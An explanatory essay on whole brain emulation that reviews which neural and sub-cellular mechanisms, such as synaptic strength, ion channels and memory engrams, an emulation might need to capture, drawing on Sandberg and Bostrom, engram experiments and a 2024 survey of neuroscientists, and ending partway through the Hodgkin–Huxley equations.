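# Sub-cellular mechanisms a brain emulation might need to capture

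## What a brain emulation would copy, and at what level of detail

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that behaves as the brain does because it runs the same processes. Researchers call the complete version whole brain emulation, and it is popularly known as uploading. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed a 2007 workshop at Oxford, set out the standard version of the idea. The plan is to preserve a brain, scan it in very thin slices, turn the images into a map of its cells and their connections, and run the map as a program. Nobody has done this faithfully for any animal, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

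The map of connections, or connectome, leaves out most of what is in a brain. Every cell contains many kinds of proteins, an internal skeleton, chemically marked DNA in its nucleus, and salts whose concentrations change as the cell works. Researchers have proposed nearly all of these as something that thought or memory depends on. If they are right about one, a scanner has to detect it and a computer has to track it, possibly in trillions of places.

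### Neurons and their parts

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its fast signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of branches called dendrites that collect signals from other cells, and one long fibre, the axon, that sends signals on. A thin membrane encloses the whole cell. Ions (charged atoms) of sodium, potassium, calcium and chlorine have different concentrations inside and outside the cell, and because the membrane lets some ions through more easily than others, a voltage builds up across it. At rest, the inside is roughly 70 thousandths of a volt negative relative to the outside.

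Two kinds of membrane protein control this voltage. Ion pumps use energy to move ions against their gradient, which keeps the concentrations unequal. Ion channels are pores that open and close, letting ions flow back down the gradient. When enough incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, sodium channels open and sodium ions rush into the cell. The rising voltage opens more sodium channels, until other channels let potassium out and bring the voltage back down. This event, called an action potential or spike, takes about a millisecond. It travels down the axon to the cell's outputs.

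Those outputs are synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. At a chemical synapse, an arriving spike lets calcium into the axon's tip, and the calcium makes small packets release neurotransmitter into a narrow gap. The neurotransmitter molecules cross the gap and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron, which raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. The size of this voltage change is the synaptic strength. A single neuron may have thousands of synapses, and their strengths change with use. On the mainstream view, which Sandberg and Bostrom share, long-term memory requires these changes in strength.

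The machinery of an ordinary cell supports a neuron's electrical activity. The nucleus holds the DNA, which the cell copies into RNA to make proteins. Chemical tags called epigenetic marks influence which genes are active. Protein filaments, chiefly actin and the thicker microtubules, form the cytoskeleton, which gives the cell its shape and carries its internal transport. Databases list about 3,000 human proteins connected with synapses, though Sandberg and Bostrom think many of them probably play no part in the signalling itself. Neurons are surrounded by the brain's other cells, called glia, and by fluid. Neuromodulators such as dopamine spread through this fluid and change how whole groups of neurons respond.

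### Emulation and simulation

An emulation reproduces a system's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation may match the outputs without reproducing the causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and repeat the writer's opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain any physical trace of that memory, so it could retrieve the memory or report that there was nothing to retrieve.

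Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. Write *x(t)* for the state of the brain at time *t* and *I* for its input. The brain follows some rule

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*

and produces an output *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A model with its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G* simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The diary model has an *F* quite unlike anything in the writer's head. Most of the argument over detail is an argument over what has to go into *x*: only synaptic strengths and voltages, or also protein states, ion concentrations and marks on DNA. Each such quantity, which the model must store and update, is a state variable.

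Taken literally, the definition is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference can grow until the copy and the original behave differently. But brains work despite being noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then does something the original might have done. This gives a reason to ignore very small effects, but only if they are random, because a small bias that always pushes in the same direction can add up instead of canceling out.

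Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as the least that should count as an emulation at all. On the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the same authors list five requirements:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate map of the brain's synapses constrains it.
- It distinguishes the brain's various types of cell.
- It represents each neuron by at least a point neuron, a single unit with no internal geometry that typically sums its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold.
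- It runs on the timescale of individual spikes.

On the website, a model counts as "whole brain" if it has 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, while the threshold in the report's text is 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the listed criteria is only a candidate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat how well its predictions match a real brain as a separate measurement.

That list includes nothing inside the neuron, and it also omits learning. Schons, who co-wrote the report, argues in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation must also include some non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and changes in wiring caused by activity. He says no existing model has all of these. Whether the longer list is right depends partly on whether the emulation must keep learning after it is switched on.

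The fidelity of an emulation is the range of physical states it represents and how finely it represents them. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, instead use the word for how closely the emulation's scores match the original person's across a battery of tests, from spike statistics to memory tasks and personal recollections. By their definition, a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic. Researchers would need these tests to find out whether the range of physical states was wide enough, although Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient.

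### What would count as success

The detail an emulation needs depends on its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible achievements in a hierarchy. The first three, a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that joins the two, come before emulation. A functional brain emulation produces activity of the right general kind, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning ability typical of its species, without reproducing a particular individual. An individual emulation has activity more like that of one specific brain than of any other, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. If the brain belonged to an animal, someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation.

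Three further criteria are whether the emulation could fill a social role, such as doing a human job or convincing the original's friends; whether it would have conscious experience of the kind the original had; and whether it would be a continuation of the original person, someone whose future that person has reason to care about. Sandberg and Bostrom set all three aside as poorly understood and hard to test. Reproducing consciousness may or may not require more detail than reproducing behaviour.

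For the parts inside a neuron, the most important step is from a generic emulation to an individual one. A generic human emulation could use values averaged over many brains, but an individual emulation needs whatever made that brain different from the rest, wherever in the cell it is. Still, the standard of keeping "most" memories allows for some loss. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a scan of preserved tissue to miss whatever existed only as ongoing activity, and they accept that this will likely cause amnesia for the period just before the scan. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, also makes the required resolution depend on the purpose. For a medical replacement of a person's brain, he requires that the subjective sense of self survive along with cognitive ability.

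### Scale separation

Every emulation leaves out detail below some level. This is legitimate when there is scale separation, meaning that the system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking the small-scale detail. NECSI's *Separation of Scales* gives the example of the Earth, which can be treated as a point when computing its orbit because its complicated internal structure averages out.

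Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which vast numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, yet a physicist can accurately predict how the beam's modes grow and decay from equations about the modes alone. Similarly, a program that emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and the steps of its processor but ignores the currents in its circuits, because the currents affect the result only through the ones and zeros. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast this with turbulence, in which whirls of every size affect one another. There is no gap in the range of sizes at which a modeller could safely stop, so predicting the large motions requires simulating the small ones. Hillerbrand (2015), in *Explanation Via Micro-reduction*, argues that in physics, quantities such as temperature and pressure can be derived from a microscopic description only in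 models whose scales separate.

Emulation would fail if brains were like turbulence, with events too small to appear in *x* constantly altering what the larger system does. The next state would then not follow from *x* and the input, so no rule *f* defined over *x* could be correct. Adding smaller things to *x* would not help as long as still smaller things affected the larger system. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that a proof of no scale separation at any level would show whole brain emulation to be infeasible. Neuroscientists could still build useful models of particular phenomena, but none would reproduce the causal structure of the whole brain.

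They see several places where a cut-off might lie. A model might replace the chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for how it affects signals and synaptic strengths, or track concentrations instead of individual molecules. Less probably, it might need to represent only clusters of neurons called minicolumns, not single neurons. They cite a 2008 experiment by Houweling and Brecht that counts against this last idea, in which stimulating one neuron was enough to influence a sensory decision. The result is little evidence about whether a model needs detail below the level of the neuron, because a neuron-level model already tracks spikes.

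There may also be no sharp line between the detail an emulation needs and the detail it can omit. A compartment model divides a neuron into small pieces, each with its own voltage and currents, and modellers often merge pieces to save computation. Linssen and Koene point out that the error grows gradually as the number of pieces falls, and that there is no established rule for how many are enough. Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the 2007 workshop, answered "Yes-ish" when the interviewer Luke Muehlhauser asked whether he accepted scale separation. He suspected that an emulation would work mostly at one level, often spike timing, and include more detail in some places, such as where different types of receptor change how two neurons communicate.

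### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala, another workshop participant, ranked the levels at which one might model a brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted the ranking. From level 5 to level 10, each level includes everything in the one before and adds to it.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information and the processing of it, as in classic AI |
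| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, with the connections typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and their connections |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes, firing properties and changing synaptic states |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation states |
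| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the ways in which proteins have joined into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds the location of those units and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the positions of individual molecules |
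| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Modelling the brain at the levels toward the bottom of the table requires less theory, because the mechanics of molecules is well understood, whereas nobody can yet write down what a brain area computes. But the computing power required rises steeply at these levels, and at level 11 it may be impossible to provide.

An informal poll at the workshop found a consensus around levels 4 to 6. Two participants had more hope for abstract models. Two others suggested that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, but that most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics. Early emulations might need the extra detail because their builders would not yet know what they could safely leave out. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual, and that the contributions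 of ion channels, internal signalling molecules and the randomness of synapses probably called for level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for individual properties at level 5.

The poll records the opinions of a small group. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants, including an economist and several philosophers, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are unlikely to be a neutral sample. Koene later complained to Muehlhauser that the document was no real roadmap, because it concentrated on scanning structure and neglected working out what each piece of tissue does to its inputs, but he agreed with most of its informal estimates of what an emulation would need. In those estimates, still-undiscovered neuromodulators and ion channels are "very likely" to be necessary, glia and electric-field effects are "possible", and quantum computation is "very unlikely". Seventeen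 years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the necessary ingredients as an open and strictly empirical question.

### Four ways a mechanism can matter

Ranking mechanisms by size can mislead about how much detail an emulation needs. Protein complexes belong to level 8, but if the state of one complex at each synapse turned out to hold memories, an emulation might need only one extra number per synapse, not an inventory of every complex in the brain. It helps to ask what a mechanism does. It may store information specific to the individual, shape activity from moment to moment, make further learning possible, or only keep the cell alive.

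Synaptic strength is the standard example of stored information. An emulation would need a separate value for each synapse, specific to the brain being copied, because averaging over many synapses would erase the differences that make up the memory. Evidence that a state stores information in this way should show that it lasts as long as the memory, differs between neighbouring components of the same kind, and changes the memory when an experimenter changes it. A scanner could still skip such a state if it could be inferred from something else in the scan. For example, if a synapse's size reliably indicated its strength, measuring the size would be enough.

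A mechanism can shape activity without recording anything. How fast a given type of ion channel opens helps to determine when a neuron fires, but the speed is mostly a property of the protein, and every cell that makes the protein shares it. Experimenters can measure it in sample cells, and modellers can fit it once per cell type. They may not even need the mechanism, as long as they capture its effect. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich in which his own two-variable model reproduced 21 features of neural firing. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which represent the membrane's currents explicitly, managed 19, at nearly a hundred times the computation. (The comparison leaves out dendrites and synapses, where a good deal of the dispute lies.)

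To learn, an emulation needs the rule by which experience changes the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation without any synaptic change would probably be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing synapses, but many may be redundant ways of carrying out a few core functions: starting a change, selecting which pattern of activity triggers it, expressing it and maintaining it. If so, a rule with a handful of state variables per synapse might replace the full network of molecules in the emulation, though nobody has shown that such a rule covers every form of learning. The birth of new neurons takes more than a week to have effects, so an emulation meant to run for a few days could probably omit it.

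An emulation can leave out processes that only keep a cell alive, because a computer has no cells to maintain. Linssen and Koene give cell metabolism and the local regulation of blood flow as examples of processes whose effects on behaviour might be very hard to detect without specific tests. An emulation might even be better off without limits on blood oxygen. Linssen and Koene also warn that it is sometimes hard to tell which processes are relevant.

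Experiments often fail to separate these roles. A drug that stops neurons from making proteins may abolish a memory because the proteins held it, because the cell needed them to complete a change somewhere else, or because the cell became ill. Evidence that a molecule affects thinking also doesn't show how finely an emulation must record it. Linssen and Koene mention a common variant of the COMT gene that is associated with better working memory. The gene's protein breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. It evidently matters to cognition, but a person inherits the same variant in every cell, so one setting for the whole brain could represent it. The same mechanism can also have two roles at once. Ion channels shape activity, but if learning changes how many of them a particular neuron has, they also store information, which fitting them by cell type would erase.

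### The positions

Several of the main positions are compatible with one another:

- Wiring and synaptic strengths hold nearly everything that is individual, and knowledge of cell types can supply the rest.
- Neurons compute with their ion channels and dendrites, so a point neuron is too simple.
- Ion pumps and shifting ion concentrations keep a short-term record of a neuron's recent activity.
- Synaptic proteins and actin hold part of a memory, and an emulation must capture their state.
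- Microtubules process information themselves, in some versions by quantum effects.
- The cell nucleus holds memories, in epigenetic marks on its DNA.
- Signals outside chemical synapses, including neuromodulators, glia and electric fields, affect activity too much to omit.

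## The view that wiring and synaptic strength are almost enough

The case that wiring and synaptic strengths hold nearly everything individual about a brain rests mainly on memory. *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016), a collection of short essays by memory researchers, describes "a clear consensus" that specific assemblies of synapses hold the engram, the physical trace of a particular memory. If this is right, a connectome that included the strength of every synapse would capture a person's memories.

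One argument for this view is based on storage capacity. Tobias Bonhoeffer, a contributor to the collection, points out that the brain has roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times more synapses than neurons. A brain that can adjust each synapse separately therefore has far more places to store information than one that can only adjust whole cells.

### How synapses change

Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in a synapse's strength that follows certain patterns of activity. Experimenters usually produce it by stimulating a bundle of axons at high frequency, or by repeatedly making the cells on both sides of a synapse fire in close succession. In the best-studied form, the neurotransmitter glutamate acts on two kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them and carry most of the ordinary signal. NMDA receptors open only if glutamate binds while the receiving cell's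 voltage is already raised, so they respond to activity on both sides at once. Calcium then flows in through the NMDA receptors and starts a chain of reactions that puts more AMPA receptors into the membrane, so the next signal causes a larger voltage change. Long-term depression (LTD) is the corresponding decrease in strength.

*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) explains why LTP looks like a memory mechanism. LTP starts quickly, affects only the synapses that took part, links inputs that arrive together, and has lasted up to a year in experiments. It requires no new proteins for the first few hours, but its later phases require them.

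Learning also changes the anatomy. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny protrusions from the dendrites, and researchers can follow individual spines in living animals under a microscope. Bonhoeffer describes an experiment in which researchers closed one eye of young mice for a few days. The visual cortex adapted and grew new spines. After the eye reopened, vision returned to normal but the new spines persisted. When the researchers closed the eye again much later, the cortex adapted faster than before and grew no additional spines. Bonhoeffer concludes that the surviving spines were a record of the first episode. In the motor cortex, learning different tasks involved different sets of spines, which is hard to explain if the unit of storage is the whole cell.

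### Tagging and reactivating a memory

A gene called *c-fos* switches on soon after a neuron fires. By attaching another gene to the same switch, experimenters can tag the cells that were active while an animal learned something. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used this method in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* to give active cells a channel that opens in blue light. The drug doxycycline blocked the tagging, so they could choose when it happened. They took mice off the drug for two days and gave them foot shocks in one chamber, which tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. They then put the mice back on the drug and moved them to a different chamber, where they had never been shocked. When the experimenters shone light through an optical fibre onto the tagged cells, the mice froze, a sign of fear.

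The mice froze only about 15% of the time, whereas mice returned to the place where they were shocked typically freeze about 60% of the time. Tagging for one day instead of two left fewer irrelevant cells with the channel and raised the figure to about 25%. Tagging and lighting both sides of the brain raised it to about 35%. The controls are more persuasive than the size of the effect. Mice that went through the same procedure without shocks did not freeze under the light, although a similar share of their cells carried the channel. Mice whose tagged cells came from a harmless chamber did not freeze either, even though they had received shocks in another chamber.

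The link between the cells and the memory can outlast ordinary forgetting. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that mice shocked at 17 days old later forgot the shocks, as young mice normally do, but that light on the cells tagged in infancy made the same mice freeze at 63 days old.

Experimenters can also remove memories. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) reviews an experiment on the mouse amygdala, a region involved in fear. Josselyn's group used a virus to make a few random cells there more excitable, and therefore more likely to join the next memory to form. After the mice had learned to fear a tone, the group killed those cells, and the mice behaved as if they had forgotten the fear. Killing a similar number of other cells had no such effect. The mice that lost the excitable cells could still learn a new fear.

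In other experiments that Josselyn and Tonegawa describe, mice acquired memories of things that never happened. Experimenters tagged the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber, then reactivated those cells while the mice received shocks in a second chamber. The mice later froze in the harmless chamber, but not in a third. Another group created a memory without any real experience by stimulating the part of the smell system that responds to a particular odour, together with a pathway for reward or aversion. When the mice later met the real odour for the first time, they approached or avoided it accordingly.

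### What the cell experiments leave open about synapses

These experiments show that activating particular cells can bring back a particular memory, and that recall can depend on those cells. They show much less about where in the cells the memory is, because light makes the whole neuron fire, and killing a neuron destroys its ion channels and nucleus along with its synapses. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last*, an essay based on the views of eight scientists, adds that the tagged cells might only trigger recall in other cells that store the information.

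Some experiments have targeted synapses directly. Abraham and colleagues describe one in which researchers used light to weaken only the spines in the motor cortex that had grown stronger during learning, and the animals lost the skill. In another, two fear memories shared some of the same cells in the amygdala, and strengthening or weakening the synapses that belonged to one memory affected only that memory. This second experiment is the best evidence here that memories depend on specific synapses rather than whole cells, because changing the shared cells as a whole should have affected both memories.

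An experiment by Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and others complicates the role of synaptic strength. Just after fear training, they gave mice a drug that blocks protein production. The next day the mice showed little fear of the chamber, and their tagged cells lacked most of the usual strengthening and extra spines. Yet shining light on those cells still made the mice freeze, even eight days after training. The tagged cells in the dentate gyrus had also kept their preferential connections to tagged cells in CA3, the next region of the hippocampus. In the collection by Poo and colleagues, Ryan, Tonegawa and Michele Pignatelli propose that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while synaptic strength controls how easily the animal can retrieve it.

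If so, a connectome would matter even more than synaptic strengths, but it would have to be very complete. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest that the surviving connections may be weak synapses that learning had converted from "silent" ones, which have NMDA receptors but no AMPA receptors. A scan that missed weak synapses, or could not tell working synapses from silent ones, might lose the memory. An emulation with the right connections but the wrong strengths might contain memories it could never recall.

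Researchers disagree about whether cells that encode a memory connect preferentially to one another. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tagged cells during fear training in CA3 and in CA1, which receives input from CA3. A week later, they used electron microscopy to reconstruct blocks of the tissue between them, each containing about 200,000 synapses. They found no strong tendency for tagged cells to connect to one another. The axons of tagged CA3 cells did have more "multisynaptic boutons", swellings that each contact several spines or dendrites. These formed whether or not the receiving cell had been active during learning. Electrical recordings from tagged CA1 cells showed no widespread change in synaptic strength, though the cells had become harder to excite.

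Other results suggest the opposite. *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* summarises live imaging of the same pathway, which showed that the cells that would join a memory were preferentially connected even before learning, and that learning added new synapses between them. Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, found that complex boutons with several spines became less common after fear training, which is hard to reconcile with the increase that Uytiepo and colleagues saw.

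This disagreement is serious for memory research but matters less for emulation, because a builder who copies every synapse would capture either pattern of wiring without needing to know which synapses belong to a memory. The lowered excitability is more of a problem, since a map of synapses would not show it.

### Memory after the brain falls silent

Surgeons sometimes operate under deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which they cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation. The brain's electrical activity can cease, and neurons can lose their normal resting voltage, yet patients keep their long-term memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, cite this as evidence that such memories do not need continuous activity. They also cite a 2009 study by Percy and colleagues, which reported that patients with high cognitive needs fully preserved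 their cognitive abilities. People can also recover old memories after a coma, but this is weaker evidence because a comatose brain usually remains electrically active.

A memory would not survive the arrest if it were held only in ongoing firing, in a voltage, or in a difference in ion concentration that runs down during that time. An emulation can therefore probably start without a record of these and still have its long-term memories. However, the evidence doesn't favour synapses over every rival, because proteins, the cytoskeleton and chemical marks on DNA can also persist through cold and electrical silence.

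Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also report that temporarily blocking protein production disrupts a memory if the block comes during or shortly after training, but does not affect recall if it comes six or more days later. So a settled memory does not depend on a constant supply of new protein, at least over short periods.

Cold also makes the dendritic spines of mature hippocampal neurons disappear, and they return in the same locations on rewarming, according to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues. The 2004 paper they cite, by Kirov and colleagues, also reports in its title that spines "proliferate excessively" on rewarming, so the original arrangement may not return exactly. If a patient's spines do the same during surgery, something else in the dendrite, or in the axon on the other side of the synapse, must also record where the synapses belong.

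That inference combines two separate findings, since nobody examined the spines of the surgical patients. If it is right, a wiring map made from a chilled brain could be missing spines that the living brain would have restored, and the scan would then also need to capture whatever guides their return. Preserving the brain while its spines were still in place would avoid this problem.

### Estimating strength from size

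An electron microscope shows the size of a synapse but cannot measure its strength directly. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021) tested whether size predicts strength. In slices of mouse somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, they recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells there. They stimulated one cell in each pair, measured the response in the other, and filled both with dye. They then used a light microscope to find every possible contact between the two cells and an electron microscope to examine each one.

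Synaptic strength rose in proportion to synapse size. Gregor Schuhknecht, one of the researchers, said in the University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength* that scientists could use this relationship to simulate how information flows through wiring maps. A structural scan might therefore give an emulation approximate strengths without a separate measurement at each synapse.

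Synapse size predicts strength linearly only on average, so the estimate for any one synapse can be wrong, and nobody knows how much error an emulation could tolerate. The experiment also covered only one kind of connection in one region of the mouse brain, so it does not show that the same rule holds for inhibitory synapses or other cell types. Holler and colleagues also found that each synapse has, on average, at least 2.7 neurotransmitter release sites, whereas the standard account held that it has one. The strength of a signal can therefore depend on how many sites release at a given moment. A single number based on the synapse's size would miss that variation, though a rule for each cell type might supply it.

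### Whether synapses are the store

Abraham and colleagues accept that synaptic change contributes to memory but doubt that anyone has proved that memories are stored at synapses. They use four tests that Martin, Grimwood and Morris proposed in 2000: learning should produce detectable changes in synaptic strength; preventing those changes should prevent learning; reversing them should erase the memory; and making the same changes in an untrained animal should create the memory.

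Most of the evidence comes from preventing the changes. It shows that an animal needs synaptic change to learn, but the memory could still be stored elsewhere. The evidence from reversing the changes, which includes the motor cortex experiment, is stronger, but weakening the synapses that lead to a memory might only cut off access to it. Abraham and colleagues find very little evidence on the last test, and nobody has written a memory into an untrained animal by setting the strengths of its synapses directly. In the odour experiment, the experimenters stimulated two pathways and left the brain to make its own changes.

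Another doubt concerns how long synapses last. Most synaptic proteins have half-lives of two to five days. Estimates of spine turnover in the cortex range from 4% a month to 40% in eight days, partly because some imaging methods disturb the tissue. In CA1, the average spine lasts a week or two. Enriching an animal's surroundings can erase experimentally induced LTP without necessarily erasing memories that depend on the hippocampus. Firing patterns also change over time, which neuroscientists call representational drift. The Transmitter gives the example of place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations, whose preferred locations shift even when the environment stays the same.

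Defenders of the synaptic view reply that a memory can persist while the synapses that store it change. Different sets of synaptic strengths can produce the same output from the same input, so a network can adjust its synapses to learn new things without losing old memories. Abraham and colleagues describe this reply themselves, and note that it keeps memory in the synapses but drops the requirement that each synapse stay fixed. Some spines also last much longer than others. How well mice retained a motor skill correlated strongly with the proportion of new cortical spines that formed and survived after training.

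A snapshot of the synaptic strengths could therefore be enough for an emulation, even if the living brain's strengths would have been different a month later. Turnover would undermine this only if something outside the synapses were restoring their strengths. In that case, the emulation could start with its memories intact and then lose them as it learned, unless it included the restoring mechanism.

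Abraham and colleagues take seriously the possibility that such a mechanism lies within the cell. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, one group disrupted a long-term memory and apparently eliminated the synaptic growth that went with it. Training too brief to teach an untrained slug then brought the memory back. Johansson and colleagues trained Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, to respond to the interval between two signals, and concluded that the record of the interval was inside the cells rather than in the circuit around them. Abraham and colleagues think the most likely place for a general memory store within the cell is the nucleus, in epigenetic marks on DNA.

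The main objection to this alternative is that learning strengthens some of a neuron's synapses and not others. LTP is attractive because it has this specificity. A store in the nucleus would need a way to record which synapses were strengthened, and Abraham and colleagues concede that nobody can explain how it could. They suggest that simple reflex learning might work well through changes to whole cells, while more complex memories require changes at individual synapses. If so, most of what makes a person individual would be in the synapses, but a wiring map would miss some learned responses.

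### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024 to find out whether the consensus that Poo and colleagues described exists. They offered $75 each to people who had published on engrams or related topics, and $20 each to people listed in the 2022 to 2024 programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Thirty-three engram researchers responded (12.1% of those with working addresses), as did 279 people from the conference group (7.3%). About three-quarters of the 312 respondents finished the survey.

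| Statement or question | Response |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory lies primarily in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details | 70.5% agreed |
| A static snapshot of the whole brain, including its biomolecules, would in principle allow someone to read out a specific memory | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| Would a successfully preserved brain retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | Median probability 41% |
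| Could an emulation reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour from its preserved structure and recordings of other members of its species? | Median probability 40% |
| Could it do so with a complete structural map and recordings of that animal's own brain cells? | Median probability 62% |

The answers behind the 41% median clustered around two peaks, one near 10% and the other near 75%, so relatively few people may hold a view near the median. The median was 30% among the engram researchers and 50% in the conference group, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could easily be chance. Self-rated expertise in memory made no clear difference to the estimate. The median respondent expected the first emulation of a roundworm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125.

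Respondents disagreed about how small a feature a scan would have to capture. Most thought it could ignore the atomic details of biomolecules, but a majority also thought it would need the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some instances. That seems to conflict with the answer of the 70.5% who placed memory primarily in wiring and synaptic strengths "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". The two answers are compatible if the molecules are needed only to measure the strengths, for example by counting receptors at a synapse, or if "primarily" allows for molecular details to hold a smaller but important part of memory.

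It is harder to explain why so many fewer people agreed that a snapshot would reveal a memory. The snapshot in the question included every biomolecule, so it would contain the memory if memory lies in wiring and synaptic strengths, and the question assumed sufficiently advanced science. Some respondents may have thought that nobody could interpret the structure without also observing activity, since 46.5% chose measurements of changing neural activity as something that might also be needed. An emulation would generate its own activity, yet the median for emulation from a preserved brain was no higher than the median for decoding. Some answers may also have been tentative, since people who had agreed with the synaptic view sometimes called their own answers "wild speculation" in written comments.

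All three authors have ties to brain preservation. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote *The Future Loves You*, a book that argues for it as a way to avoid death. Emil Kendziorra runs a company that sells cryopreservation, and Andrew McKenzie works for a brain preservation organisation. CryoDAO, which funds cryopreservation research, paid for the survey. In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, McKenzie presents the survey partly as a way to test the field's basic premise without relying on any one researcher's judgement. The invitation described the subject only as the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people responded because they already favoured preservation. The 41% from the preservation question is for an ideal procedure on a laboratory animal, so it does not apply to a person whose brain has deteriorated before preservation.

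## The view that ion channels and dendrites must be modelled

A perfect record of wiring and synaptic strengths would still leave out how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. That depends on which types of ion channel the neuron has, how many of each, and where they sit on the cell. On this view, two neurons with identical connections can respond differently to the same input, so an emulation that treats them alike will get the brain's activity wrong. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, argue that researchers have underestimated the currents through a neuron's own channels because they have long relied on simplified model neurons.

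The pyloric network, a small circuit that controls part of the lobster's stomach, gives a clear example. Its three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in turn. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated it with three model cells joined by seven synapses. When they kept all the synaptic strengths the same and swapped in cells with different numbers of ion channels, the output changed drastically. In one version, a single cell fired continuously while the other two stayed silent; in another, the cells burst in the wrong order; and a third produced a normal rhythm.

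### The equations for a piece of neuron

To model a patch of membrane, neuroscientists generally use a version of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations:

*C dV/dt = −Σ gₖ (V − Eₖ) + I*

Here *V* is the voltage across the membrane and *C* is its capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change the voltage by a given amount. The sum covers every type of channel *k* in the patch. The conductance *gₖ* measures how easily ions can pass through all the channels of that type at a given moment. *Eₖ* is the reversal potential, the voltage at which the ions have no net tendency to flow in either direction, and *I* is any current from a synapse or an electrode. (The equation leaves out the small current that ion pumps carry.)

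*Physics-constrained inference of somatic dynamics from dendritic recordings with sparse somatic supervision* (Oujbara, Ambrosio and Aziz-Alaoui, 2026) uses a model neuron with a reversal potential of 45 millivolts for sodium and −80 millivolts for potassium. Opening sodium channels therefore pulls the neuron's voltage up towards 45 millivolts, and opening potassium channels pulls it down towards −80.

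Conductances change as channels open and close. For the fast sodium current,

*g = ḡ m³ h*

where *ḡ* is the conductance with every channel open, which depends on how many channels the patch has. The variable *m* is the fraction of activation gates that are open, and it appears cubed because three of them must open before a channel conducts. The variable *h* is the fraction of channels that a slower gate has not yet shut. Each gate *x* follows the rule

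*dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τ(V)*

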